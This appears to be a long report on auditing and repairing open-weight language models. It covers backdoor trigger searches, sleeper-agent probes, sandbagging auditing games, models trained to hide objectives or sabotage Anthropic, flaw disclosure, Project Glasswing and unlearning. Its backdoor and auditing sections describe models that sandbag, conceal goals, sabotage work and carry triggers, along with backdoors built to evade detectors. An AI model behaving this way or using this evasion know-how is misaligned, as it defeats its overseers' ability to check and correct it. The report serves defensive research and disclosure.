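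Three other searches were more sophisticated, adjusting a string step by step to make it more effective, but they found general-purpose jailbreaks and never recovered a planted trigger. Some models were so easy to jailbreak that the ranking was useless. In one version of Qwen3-4B, trained to label dangerous requests as safe when it saw the trigger, 97% of the random word pieces had the same effect as the trigger.

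Hughes and colleagues measured how each string affected the link between the model's weights and its refusals. Planted triggers weakened that link much more than most jailbreaks did, so filtering on this measure removed most of these false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. The researchers also argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, whether or not anyone finds the trigger.

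Some triggers are ideas rather than phrases. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. A search through word pieces won't find this behaviour unless the searcher already suspects who the target is. However, such triggers can also work for people other than the target, which gives a searcher more chances to find the behaviour. A model that had learned to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

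Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to this kind of trigger, using the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Investigators can sometimes find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistical test that identifies a word piece from the trigger using only the weights. The test was right for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It failed on all 16 backdoors that an attacker had trained to evade it, and those backdoors still worked perfectly. Attackers can practise against any published detection method, so a success rate measured on backdoors made without the detector in mind is probably an upper limit.

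### Comparing a model with its relatives

A fine-tuned model is easier to investigate when the original is also public. Anyone suspicious of a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b can run it alongside OpenAI's own weights and see where the two differ. This comparison requires a trustworthy original, so it doesn't work when the suspicion is about the original developer. It will also turn up the harmless changes that the fine-tuning was meant to make.

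Differences in ordinary test scores are rarely enough to reveal a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with versions fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The average score on four standard benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%, so it may be worth checking. But an outsider will seldom have such a closely matched clean version for comparison.

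Methods that use a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, can produce better clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports testing one such method on a publicly available copy of Llama-2-7B with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. The method's top group of suspicious prompts was about being deployed, including "you are now deployed", but none of these prompts set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of passages from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without setting off the backdoor.

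An investigator would still learn from the activation method's hints which subject to pursue. Microsoft's scanner did better on the Llama-2 model, recovering a working trigger almost letter for letter. It had an advantage because the trigger was a fixed phrase that the model had memorised. The activation method's hints could also help when the trigger is a theme.

An attacker can make a comparison harder by training the backdoored model to match the original whenever the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues tried this on four models, with mixed results. Backdoors that turned the model's tone negative worked on the three smaller models, which showed the behaviour about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. The fourth model, with 8 billion weights, saw its scores on ordinary benchmarks fall by roughly half. Backdoors meant to switch off refusals worked only about 9% of the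 time, compared with 39% under normal training. The extra training roughly doubled the computing required.

### Reading activations while the model runs

A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model is in a particular state, such as being about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests on sleeper-agent models in which probes reportedly scored above 99% on a measure called AUROC. This means that, given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that wouldn't, the probe rated the dangerous one higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of examples that did not include the trigger.

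A probe can detect a trigger only when someone enters it, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one beforehand. Whoever runs the model can also leave the probe off. Even a probe with a high AUROC may raise many false alarms, because triggered prompts may be extremely rare among millions of ordinary ones.

Researchers can look more closely with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, applied this method to models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Individual features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning them off may leave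 the behaviour in place. The researchers already knew the triggers, so this is a way to study a backdoor after finding it.

### Testing for deliberate underperformance

UK AISI tested ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team hides a problem in a model and another looks for it. Taylor and colleagues describe how a red team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

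A blue team of three or four people had 160 hours in total to find the two sandbaggers among five models. The team read transcripts, tried special prompts and used probes trained to detect deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, and would do at least as badly as the blue team about 19% of the time.

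The blue team couldn't identify the sandbaggers by reading their outputs because the red team had trained them to imitate a real, weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also flagged normal models that behaved oddly, so the blue team didn't know which results to trust.

The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of normal models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

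Restoring a model's full performance through training may be enough for someone who wants to know how dangerous it is. The higher score is the one to use, whether the lower one came from sandbagging or from an unfamiliar question format. Outside testers often lack the access needed for this kind of training, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes, but they have it with an open-weight model.

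Fine-tuning that only stopped the models from refusing did not remove the sandbagging, so a tampering evaluation that only removes refusals could still underestimate a model's ability. When a model underperformed only on selected tests, training it on other tests did not restore its performance. A tester therefore needs at least one correct answer to the kind of task being tested, which is hard to write when the task is open-ended. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been trained to.

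### Auditing games and automated auditors

In an earlier game at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward, even when users would not want it. For example, they taught it that the scoring system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit to the objective.

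Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. The successful teams found the objective by locating the small set of training documents that described what the scoring system supposedly rewarded. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search for text with similar meaning would have worked too.

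People who download an open-weight model usually have its weights but not its training data. None of the four teams was in that position, so the game can't show how well these users would do, but it does suggest that publishing the data would help them a great deal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has since released a copy of the model and its datasets, so outsiders can try their own methods on it.

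*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* argues for automating audits because human auditors are scarce and anyone who repeats an auditing exercise already knows the answer. An auditing agent is a language model that invents situations, plays the user, and scores how the tested model behaves.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested one such agent on five versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of the versions to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit from about 700 starting instructions, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all three saboteurs, with more than 97% confidence in each, and put the chance that either of the other two was a saboteur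 below 50%.

The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and usually flagged it in the individual transcripts, but it did not show in the averages because even the harmless versions behaved oddly fairly often. The researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. Anyone using such an agent should do the same, since a rare but serious behaviour barely changes an average.

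This was an easier test than the sandbagging game. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The auditors also knew they were looking for sabotage of Anthropic. An outsider testing a new open-weight model would first have to think of the right situation to test.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

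In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, is about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

Their most general result concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. A malicious trainer can take any classifier and make a backdoored version that gives an output the attacker chooses when the input is changed slightly. No such tester with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The trigger is in effect a signature that the backdoored model checks, so finding a trigger without the attacker's secret key would mean forging a signature.

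With the weights, a tester could look for the part of the model that checks the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some cases even the weights and training data don't help a tester find the backdoor, but only for much simpler models. Their main case is random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer picks a large set of calculations at random and then trains the model only to combine their results. A malicious trainer can create a backdoor by picking the calculations from a slightly different distribution. To tell the two distributions apart, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem, related to lattices, that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a small type of neural network, under a different assumption.

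Neither proof shows that someone could hide a backdoor this way in a large language model with public weights, so the theorem doesn't contradict Microsoft's success in finding backdoors that attackers might plant today. But it does mean that, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody can build a detector guaranteed to work on every kind of model.

It may be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to do this for some classifiers by adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the outputs. Similarly, UK AISI's blue team restored both sandbagging models to full performance by training on one example, although the team couldn't reliably tell which models had been sandbagging.

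## Reporting a flaw and warning those exposed to it

Someone who finds a backdoor or a dangerous ability in an open-weight model has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when to go public. Security researchers already have a routine for software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but it suits open weights badly, mostly because it relies on a patch.

### How disclosure works for software

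A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install it. A deadline discourages the maintainer from putting the work off. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers by convention publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainer finishes early.

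Anthropic, whose models now find many flaws, is shortening its deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets for flaws it reports from January 2027: 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for the rest and 7 for any that attackers are already using. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will normally withhold the full technical details for another 30 days. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, the company will turn to an outside coordinator.

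The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which also helps when one flaw affects many companies' products. After nearly three decades of this work, its staff wrote in its *CVD Guide* that many questions about disclosure have no single right answer. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives many flaws a number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about.

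### What open weights lack

The routine depends on somebody being responsible for the product. DeepSeek can retrain R1, but it doesn't control a stranger's merge of R1 with another model, and the stranger may have abandoned the account used to upload it. Abandoned software poses a similar problem. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, an official from the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a CVE number.

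Disclosure also depends on a patch that fixes the flaw. A patch for ordinary software often changes only a few lines of code, and the person who reported the flaw can rerun the attack to see whether it still works. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of a flaw, and may cost a lot or make the system perform worse. It advises people who report such flaws to emphasise mitigations (ways to limit the damage) over patches.

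Users also have to hear about the patch, because a downloaded weights file can't update itself the way a browser can. Hugging Face counts the downloads of GLM-5.3, but there is no public list of who is running it, and an inference provider's customers may not know which weights file the provider is using.

### Flaws in models and flaws that models find

A flaw doesn't raise these problems merely because a model found it. If GLM-5.3 discovers a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maintainer can still patch it and users can update. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which AI companies number the flaws their models discover, provided a person has validated them. If the software's maker has no numbering authority of its own, the AI company can assign a number and publish after 72 hours.

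Programs that load a model can also have ordinary flaws. Some file formats let a weights file run hidden code when someone opens it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* treats this as a flaw in the format or the loading program, since switching to a safer format removes the risk.

Flaws in a model's weights rarely qualify for a CVE number. The CVE programme's definition covers weaknesses that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that jailbreaks don't belong on the list, because every model is open to them and a number would give users nothing to act on. It allows a possible exception for deliberately backdoored weights, where the fault is reproducible and specific to one file. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record a similar view from a working group, which thought most problems arise in applications of AI models. OpenAI (2025)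 assigns CVE numbers to flaws in the software it distributes, but not to jailbreaks or other model behaviour.

NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in keeping their faults off the list. Its argument is convincing for jailbreaks in general, but less so for the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when a prompt mentioned Tibet, because a company could check whether it uses that model and stop using it.

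Other schemes are broader. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also assigns identifiers to model behaviour. Its entry AVID-2026-R0059, for example, is a jailbreak that poses as an urgent health inquiry and affects several models. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, record both hazards and harm that has already happened. Listing a flaw makes it easier to refer to, but doesn't warn users who don't look it up.

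### Reporting an unsafe behaviour

R1's insecure code is the kind of flaw that ordinary users want fixed. Suppose a tester had just found it.

The tester should confirm a flaw before telling anyone. Among 120 phrases, chance could produce a gap like the one CrowdStrike found for Tibet, so the tester should rerun the test on that phrase alone. With 1,000 new, independent answers to each prompt, four times as many as CrowdStrike had, the standard error of the gap would halve to about 1.9 points, and a real gap of 8.2 points would stand out clearly. The report should include the prompts, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the exact weights file, so that others can repeat the test.

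The tester's next step is to find out which copies have the flaw. They could try DeepSeek's later R1-0528, the most popular quantised and fine-tuned versions, and one or two hosted services, whose hidden system prompts might change the result. Nobody can test every derivative, so the report should list the ones the tester tried, including those that passed.

The tester should tell DeepSeek first, because it is best placed to retrain the original model. Hugging Face, the inference providers and the makers of coding tools built on R1 should be told soon afterwards, since they can warn people DeepSeek can't identify. The tester can publish most of the details, and users need to know which phrases trigger the flaw so they can check their own code. But an attacker might look for security holes in websites built for Uyghur groups, so the tester should privately warn the owner of any live site before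 naming it.

The tester can reasonably publish well before the usual 90 days, because users can protect themselves without a new model. They can leave the customer's location and politics out of the prompt, have another tool review the code, or switch models. If the tester waited for DeepSeek, users would go on producing insecure code in the meantime.

### Reporting a dangerous ability

A tester might instead find that an open-weight model, after cheap fine-tuning, can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a known pathogen. The tester faces the same decisions, but most of the answers change.

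To confirm the finding, the tester needs biologists who can judge the model's advice and harmless tasks that stand in for the real one. The tester should involve few people and keep the modified weights offline. Checking other models is also more important than it was for R1, because action against one release would achieve little if three older open models can do the same after the same training.

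The developer needs to know about the flaw, mainly so that it can change or hold back its next model. A government body such as CAISI or UK AISI should hear at least as early, because it can alert health and security agencies in confidence. Companies that control something an attacker would need should also hear at least as early. The general public can do very little with the details.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks can help a tester decide what to withhold. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Publishing a method raises the last score to its maximum. Anthropic also allows a higher rating when there is no near-term remedy, which is usually the case once weights are public. By this reasoning,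 the tester should withhold the prompts, the training data and the modified weights, but can still publish that the ability exists, roughly what it cost to bring out, and what defenders should do.

The danger can fade over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. A tester can therefore review the decision periodically. A fixed deadline makes more sense for software, because the details lose most of their value to attackers after people have patched. If there is no patch, the details may be just as dangerous after 90 days.

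Withholding details also stops other people from checking the claim. Anthropic (2026) publishes a hash of each of its software findings, a short code computed from the full text. Nobody can realistically recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can confirm that the two match. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding since publishing the hash, but not that the finding was right. To check that, a second team would have to see the details in confidence.

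### Standard reports and shared channels

A tester who wants to warn all these organisations may have to fill in a separate form for each. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith testers, and shared channels that would pass one report to everyone affected. The proposal grew out of a 2024 workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to reports by tag. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Inference providers and the makers of derivatives could subscribe to the same tag.

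*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The four forms for AI companies' products each covered only that company's own systems. The researchers saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

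Their own system, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 questions, six of them required. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse images, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it can send the report to whichever developers, databases and agencies the reporter selects. One option is VINCE, which CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC staff can issue CVE numbers and public notes, and a note could be useful even for a flaw that doesn't qualify for a number.

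FLARE-AI puts much of the 2025 proposal into practice, but it does less for open weights. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws spreading through fine-tuning for future work. They consulted 49 experts, mainly from North American and European organisations. The developers included Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face but no Chinese company, although China produces many of the leading open-weight models. The team has tried prototypes with security researchers but hasn't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI is also meant for voluntary reports and doesn't prepare those regulators require.

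### Legal protection for testers

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that people who test closed models risk losing their accounts or being sued, because leading companies' terms forbid the research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI testing in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to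 support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbour doesn't protect someone testing the systems of a company that hasn't adopted it.

A tester who runs downloaded weights needs less of this protection, because the developer has no account to close and a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 doesn't forbid safety tests. The tester still has to follow the terms of any hosted service they use, and the laws against possessing illegal images or breaking into other people's systems. Uploading a model with its safeguards removed to prove that the attack works would be much harder to defend as good faith than reporting the success rate.

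### Project Glasswing

Even when nobody can remove a dangerous ability from the copies of a model in circulation, the likely targets can still prepare. Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's extension to about 150 more organisations.

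Around the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly tied with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. The original partners therefore had a head start of about 20 weeks. In July, UK AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, and it describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. Z.ai itself gave much less notice, holding the weights back for two weeks and giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, Axios reported.

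How much a head start helps depends on how quickly the owner of a system can act. If attackers can exploit a flaw only once the open model arrives, and defenders learn of it at the beginning of the head start, the system is exposed for

time to write the patch + time to install it − head start,

or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose the patch takes two weeks to write and four to install. A company with a 20-week head start has closed the hole long before the open model arrives, while a company with no warning is exposed for six weeks. If the owner updates a machine only once a year, it could still be exposed for 34 weeks after a 20-week head start.

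Many patches took far longer than two weeks to write. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers. Garrity (2026) checked the results for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Glasswing was then nearly five months old, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at about the same time. Anthropic's models had produced 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or 12%.

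In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But at the time it knew of patches for only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average presumably leaves out those that take longer to patch.

The model found flaws faster than people could confirm, write up and repair them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving the details.

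The headline numbers probably overstate the danger. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved that rating. Garrity compared ratings for flaws assessed by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. However, the open-source figures exclude flaws that partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own products, where the head start probably helped most.

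### Owners who can't patch in time

A published patch can increase the risk to people who install it late, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 turned some published patches into working attacks. Anthropic's 30-day delay before publishing technical details gives less protection if attackers can use a model to work out those details from the patch.

Secrecy may not last either, because someone else can find the same flaw. Garrity's check gives this worry some support, since maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. In April, Stanley (2026) told an open-source security mailing list that it was tempting to assume that anything found with a language model was trivial for others to find, and to stop keeping such flaws secret while working on a patch. Dropping secrecy would be a mistake for flaws that only the best closed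 models can find.

Some owners will stay exposed however much notice they get. A hospital may need a manufacturer's approval before it updates a scanner, a factory may be unable to stop its production line, and the maker of an old device may have gone out of business. These owners need protection that works without a patch. Anthropic recommends familiar measures such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice a break-in. Owners can also disconnect vulnerable machines from the internet. It is unclear how much these steps would slow an attacking model, because UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

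### Defenders with open models

Open-weight models can help defenders too. Glasswing has invited about 200 organisations, while anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3. UK AISI points out that users can host an open model privately without sending data back to its developer, which helps a company that can't show its code to outsiders. In *Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, CISA also sees significant value in open models for strengthening cybersecurity, but it wrote this when the models were much weaker at hacking.

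Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on repairs. Defenders have to fix every important flaw, because an attacker may need only one that works. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes open models as valuable for defence but finds that faster discovery has not led to faster repair.

Models can also write the patches. At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. A bank with engineers to review and release the fixes can benefit immediately, but an abandoned project has nobody to accept them.

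Even a temporary restriction on a dangerous model can give defenders time, although a column in Lawfare calls keeping such models away from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on tightening security. Glasswing's partners had a head start only because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back.

### Screening DNA orders

Some defences against biological misuse don't require millions of people to update anything. Someone following a model's instructions to make a virus may need to order DNA, and many companies that make DNA compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used a model with safeguards, a model without them or a textbook. A tester who finds a dangerous biological ability in a model can warn these companies in confidence, and they can look more closely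 at the relevant orders without telling the public why.

However, a determined buyer may find a company that doesn't screen orders. Screening also doesn't stop anyone from obtaining a pathogen or poison without ordering DNA.

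## Repairing the weights and checking the repair

Screening DNA orders and patching software protect people from a model without changing it. When the flaw is in the weights, someone can also try to correct them and publish the result. Two companies have done this with DeepSeek-R1, and outside tests of one repair show how easily an incomplete repair can look complete.

### Who can make a repair

The developer is usually best placed to repair a model, because it has the training data, computers and code that produced it. But it may not see the behaviour as a flaw. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, refused some questions about Chinese politics and answered many others with government slogans. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports a test in which the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai put 50 sensitive questions about China to several models. In Chinese, the original R1 fully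 answered 30% of them, while DeepSeek's May 2025 update, R1-0528, fully answered 2%. In English, the update was slightly more open than the original.

A company that uses a model can repair its own copy, as Perplexity and Microsoft did with R1, or leave the job to its customers. NVIDIA offered R1 to businesses through its own software for $4,500 a year per graphics chip. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found no sign that NVIDIA had retrained the model in its trial version. In its product information, NVIDIA called trustworthy AI a "shared responsibility" with the developers who use its services.

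Anyone else with the weights can attempt a repair if they can pay for the computing. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) judged that retraining a model of about 700 billion weights was beyond an academic budget. That is probably right for a large retraining like Perplexity's. A small correction may cost much less, since FAR.AI's researchers used only 51 examples and one server to change how a 405-billion-weight Llama model handled dangerous requests.

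### Methods of repair

The most direct method is corrective fine-tuning. The repairer collects prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, writes a good answer to each, adds ordinary examples so the model keeps its other skills, and trains the model on the mixture. Writing the answers can be the hardest part. Perplexity reported that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

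The repairer can also leave the original weights alone and train an adapter. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. With the adapter, the layer multiplies by W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The repairer can publish the adapter as a small file, and users can switch it off or merge it permanently into the weights.

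Direct editing means looking for the weights that produce a behaviour and changing or deleting them, with little retraining. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that did this to R1, some while compressing the model. They removed the weights most associated with censorship and reported that the model then answered political questions and largely kept its benchmark scores. It is hard to find weights that affect only the unwanted behaviour.

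An external filter leaves the weights unchanged. An inference provider can install one for all its customers at once, which can greatly change how a service responds. Naseh and colleagues sent 10,030 politically sensitive prompts to their own copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13 of them. Alibaba's web chatbot was much stricter with the same model, though outsiders can't see how the chatbot works.

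### How unlearning works

Unlearning is meant for cases where the model knows something it shouldn't. The repairer prepares a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. Training then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = λ × E_retain(θ) − E_forget(θ)

θ stands for all the model's weights. E_retain is the model's average error on the retain set, and E_forget is its average error on the forget set. The minus sign means that training raises the error on the forget set. The repairer uses λ to set how strongly training protects other knowledge. The error on a single question is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. This error is zero when the model is certain of that answer and grows as p falls.

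Suppose we want the model to forget that Ottawa is the capital of Canada but still remember that Paris is the capital of France. The table compares two changes that training might make.

| | Probability of "Ottawa" | Probability of "Paris" | L if λ = 2 | L if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.00 | −0.05 |
| Gentle change | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.09 | −2.20 |
| Harsh change | 0.01 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −3.00 |

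With λ = 2, the gentle change gives the lower value, so training leads to that change. With λ = 1, training leads to the harsh change, which nearly eliminates "Ottawa" but also makes the model forget Paris.

The error on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering L by making the model worse. Some newer methods use a formula that levels off as the error rises. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations towards a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set, and keeps them close to their original values on the retain set.

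None of these formulas measures whether the model has lost the knowledge. The one above rewards the model for giving a low probability to particular answers to particular questions, which it can do while still knowing the answers.

### Trying to delete one skill

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, published in November 2026, Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection tested whether developers can use current methods to remove a dangerous ability after a test has found it. The removal had to leave related skills intact and withstand both fine-tuning and abliteration, an edit that suppresses refusals. None of the methods they tried met all these requirements.

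They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, including facts about geography, invented facts about film directors, and programming in the language Perl. Their models had between 67 million and 8 billion weights, and they worked mostly on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They measured Perl skill by running the model's programs to see whether they worked. They counted an edit as too damaging if the pass rate in Python or Bash, two other programming languages, fell by ten percentage points, or if the model's error on general text rose by 0.05.

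Facts often survived in a form that the usual test missed. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse 159 geography questions, and both copies refused all of them. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, and asked the trained copies to judge each suggestion yes or no. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the untouched model. This shows that the copies still had the knowledge, although an attacker would have gained little from the method, because the small model's own majority answer was right for 85% of the questions.

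RMU gave a similar result. The deepest edits cut the models' accuracy at choosing the correct sentence completion to between 47% and 60%, but the same models chose correctly every time when Proud and Fram ranked the options by the probability of a "yes". All 24 versions of the edit also did too much damage elsewhere.

Perl was hard to remove without breaking something else. In one run that edited all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems solved fell slowly from 94% to 46% over 367 training steps, then dropped to 11% within six more. A developer who wanted to stop between 46% and 11% would have had only those few steps to do it. Tracking the probability of correct answers during training is easier than running programs, but it didn't help much, because the same drop in probability could correspond to very different losses. At the same drop, one method had removed 76% to 93% of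 the model's Perl performance and another only 8% to 15%.

Editing a single layer was easier to control. In all five runs, Proud and Fram could stop after the model had lost a little over half of its Perl performance, with damage to other skills still within their limits. But when they retrained those five models on eight examples, each regained at least half of what it had lost. In another experiment, they edited all the layers and tried to stop training at the right moment, but Bash performance broke first in three of five runs. After they added Bash examples to the retain set, Bash broke first in all five new runs.

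Gentle edits had a different problem: rounding. Developers usually train at high precision and then save the weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.0123, this format's possible values are about 0.00006 apart. If training changes such a weight by 0.00001, saving the file rounds it back to where it started, while a change of 0.0001 is large enough to be kept. In early runs, the unlearning effect was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the model during training.

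Rounding can also undo most of an attack. When Proud and Fram retrained an edited model very gently on eight examples, rounding it to 16 bits removed about 82% of the recovered Perl skill. Rounding is no defence, though, because an attacker can keep almost all of the skill by training a little harder.

Proud and Fram also tried to find the weights or features responsible for a piece of knowledge before removing them. This should have spared neighbouring skills, but none of the four methods clearly beat an untargeted edit:

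- On the 67-million-weight model, deleting components either left the target fact in place or damaged its neighbours.
- On Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the parts linked to facts about film directors lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged related facts. RMU removed about 70 points, though the researchers hadn't checked how much other damage it did at that depth.
- On Google's Gemma-2-2b, removing features linked to Harry Potter and Ireland made the knowledge harder to bring back, but so did removing some features chosen at random.
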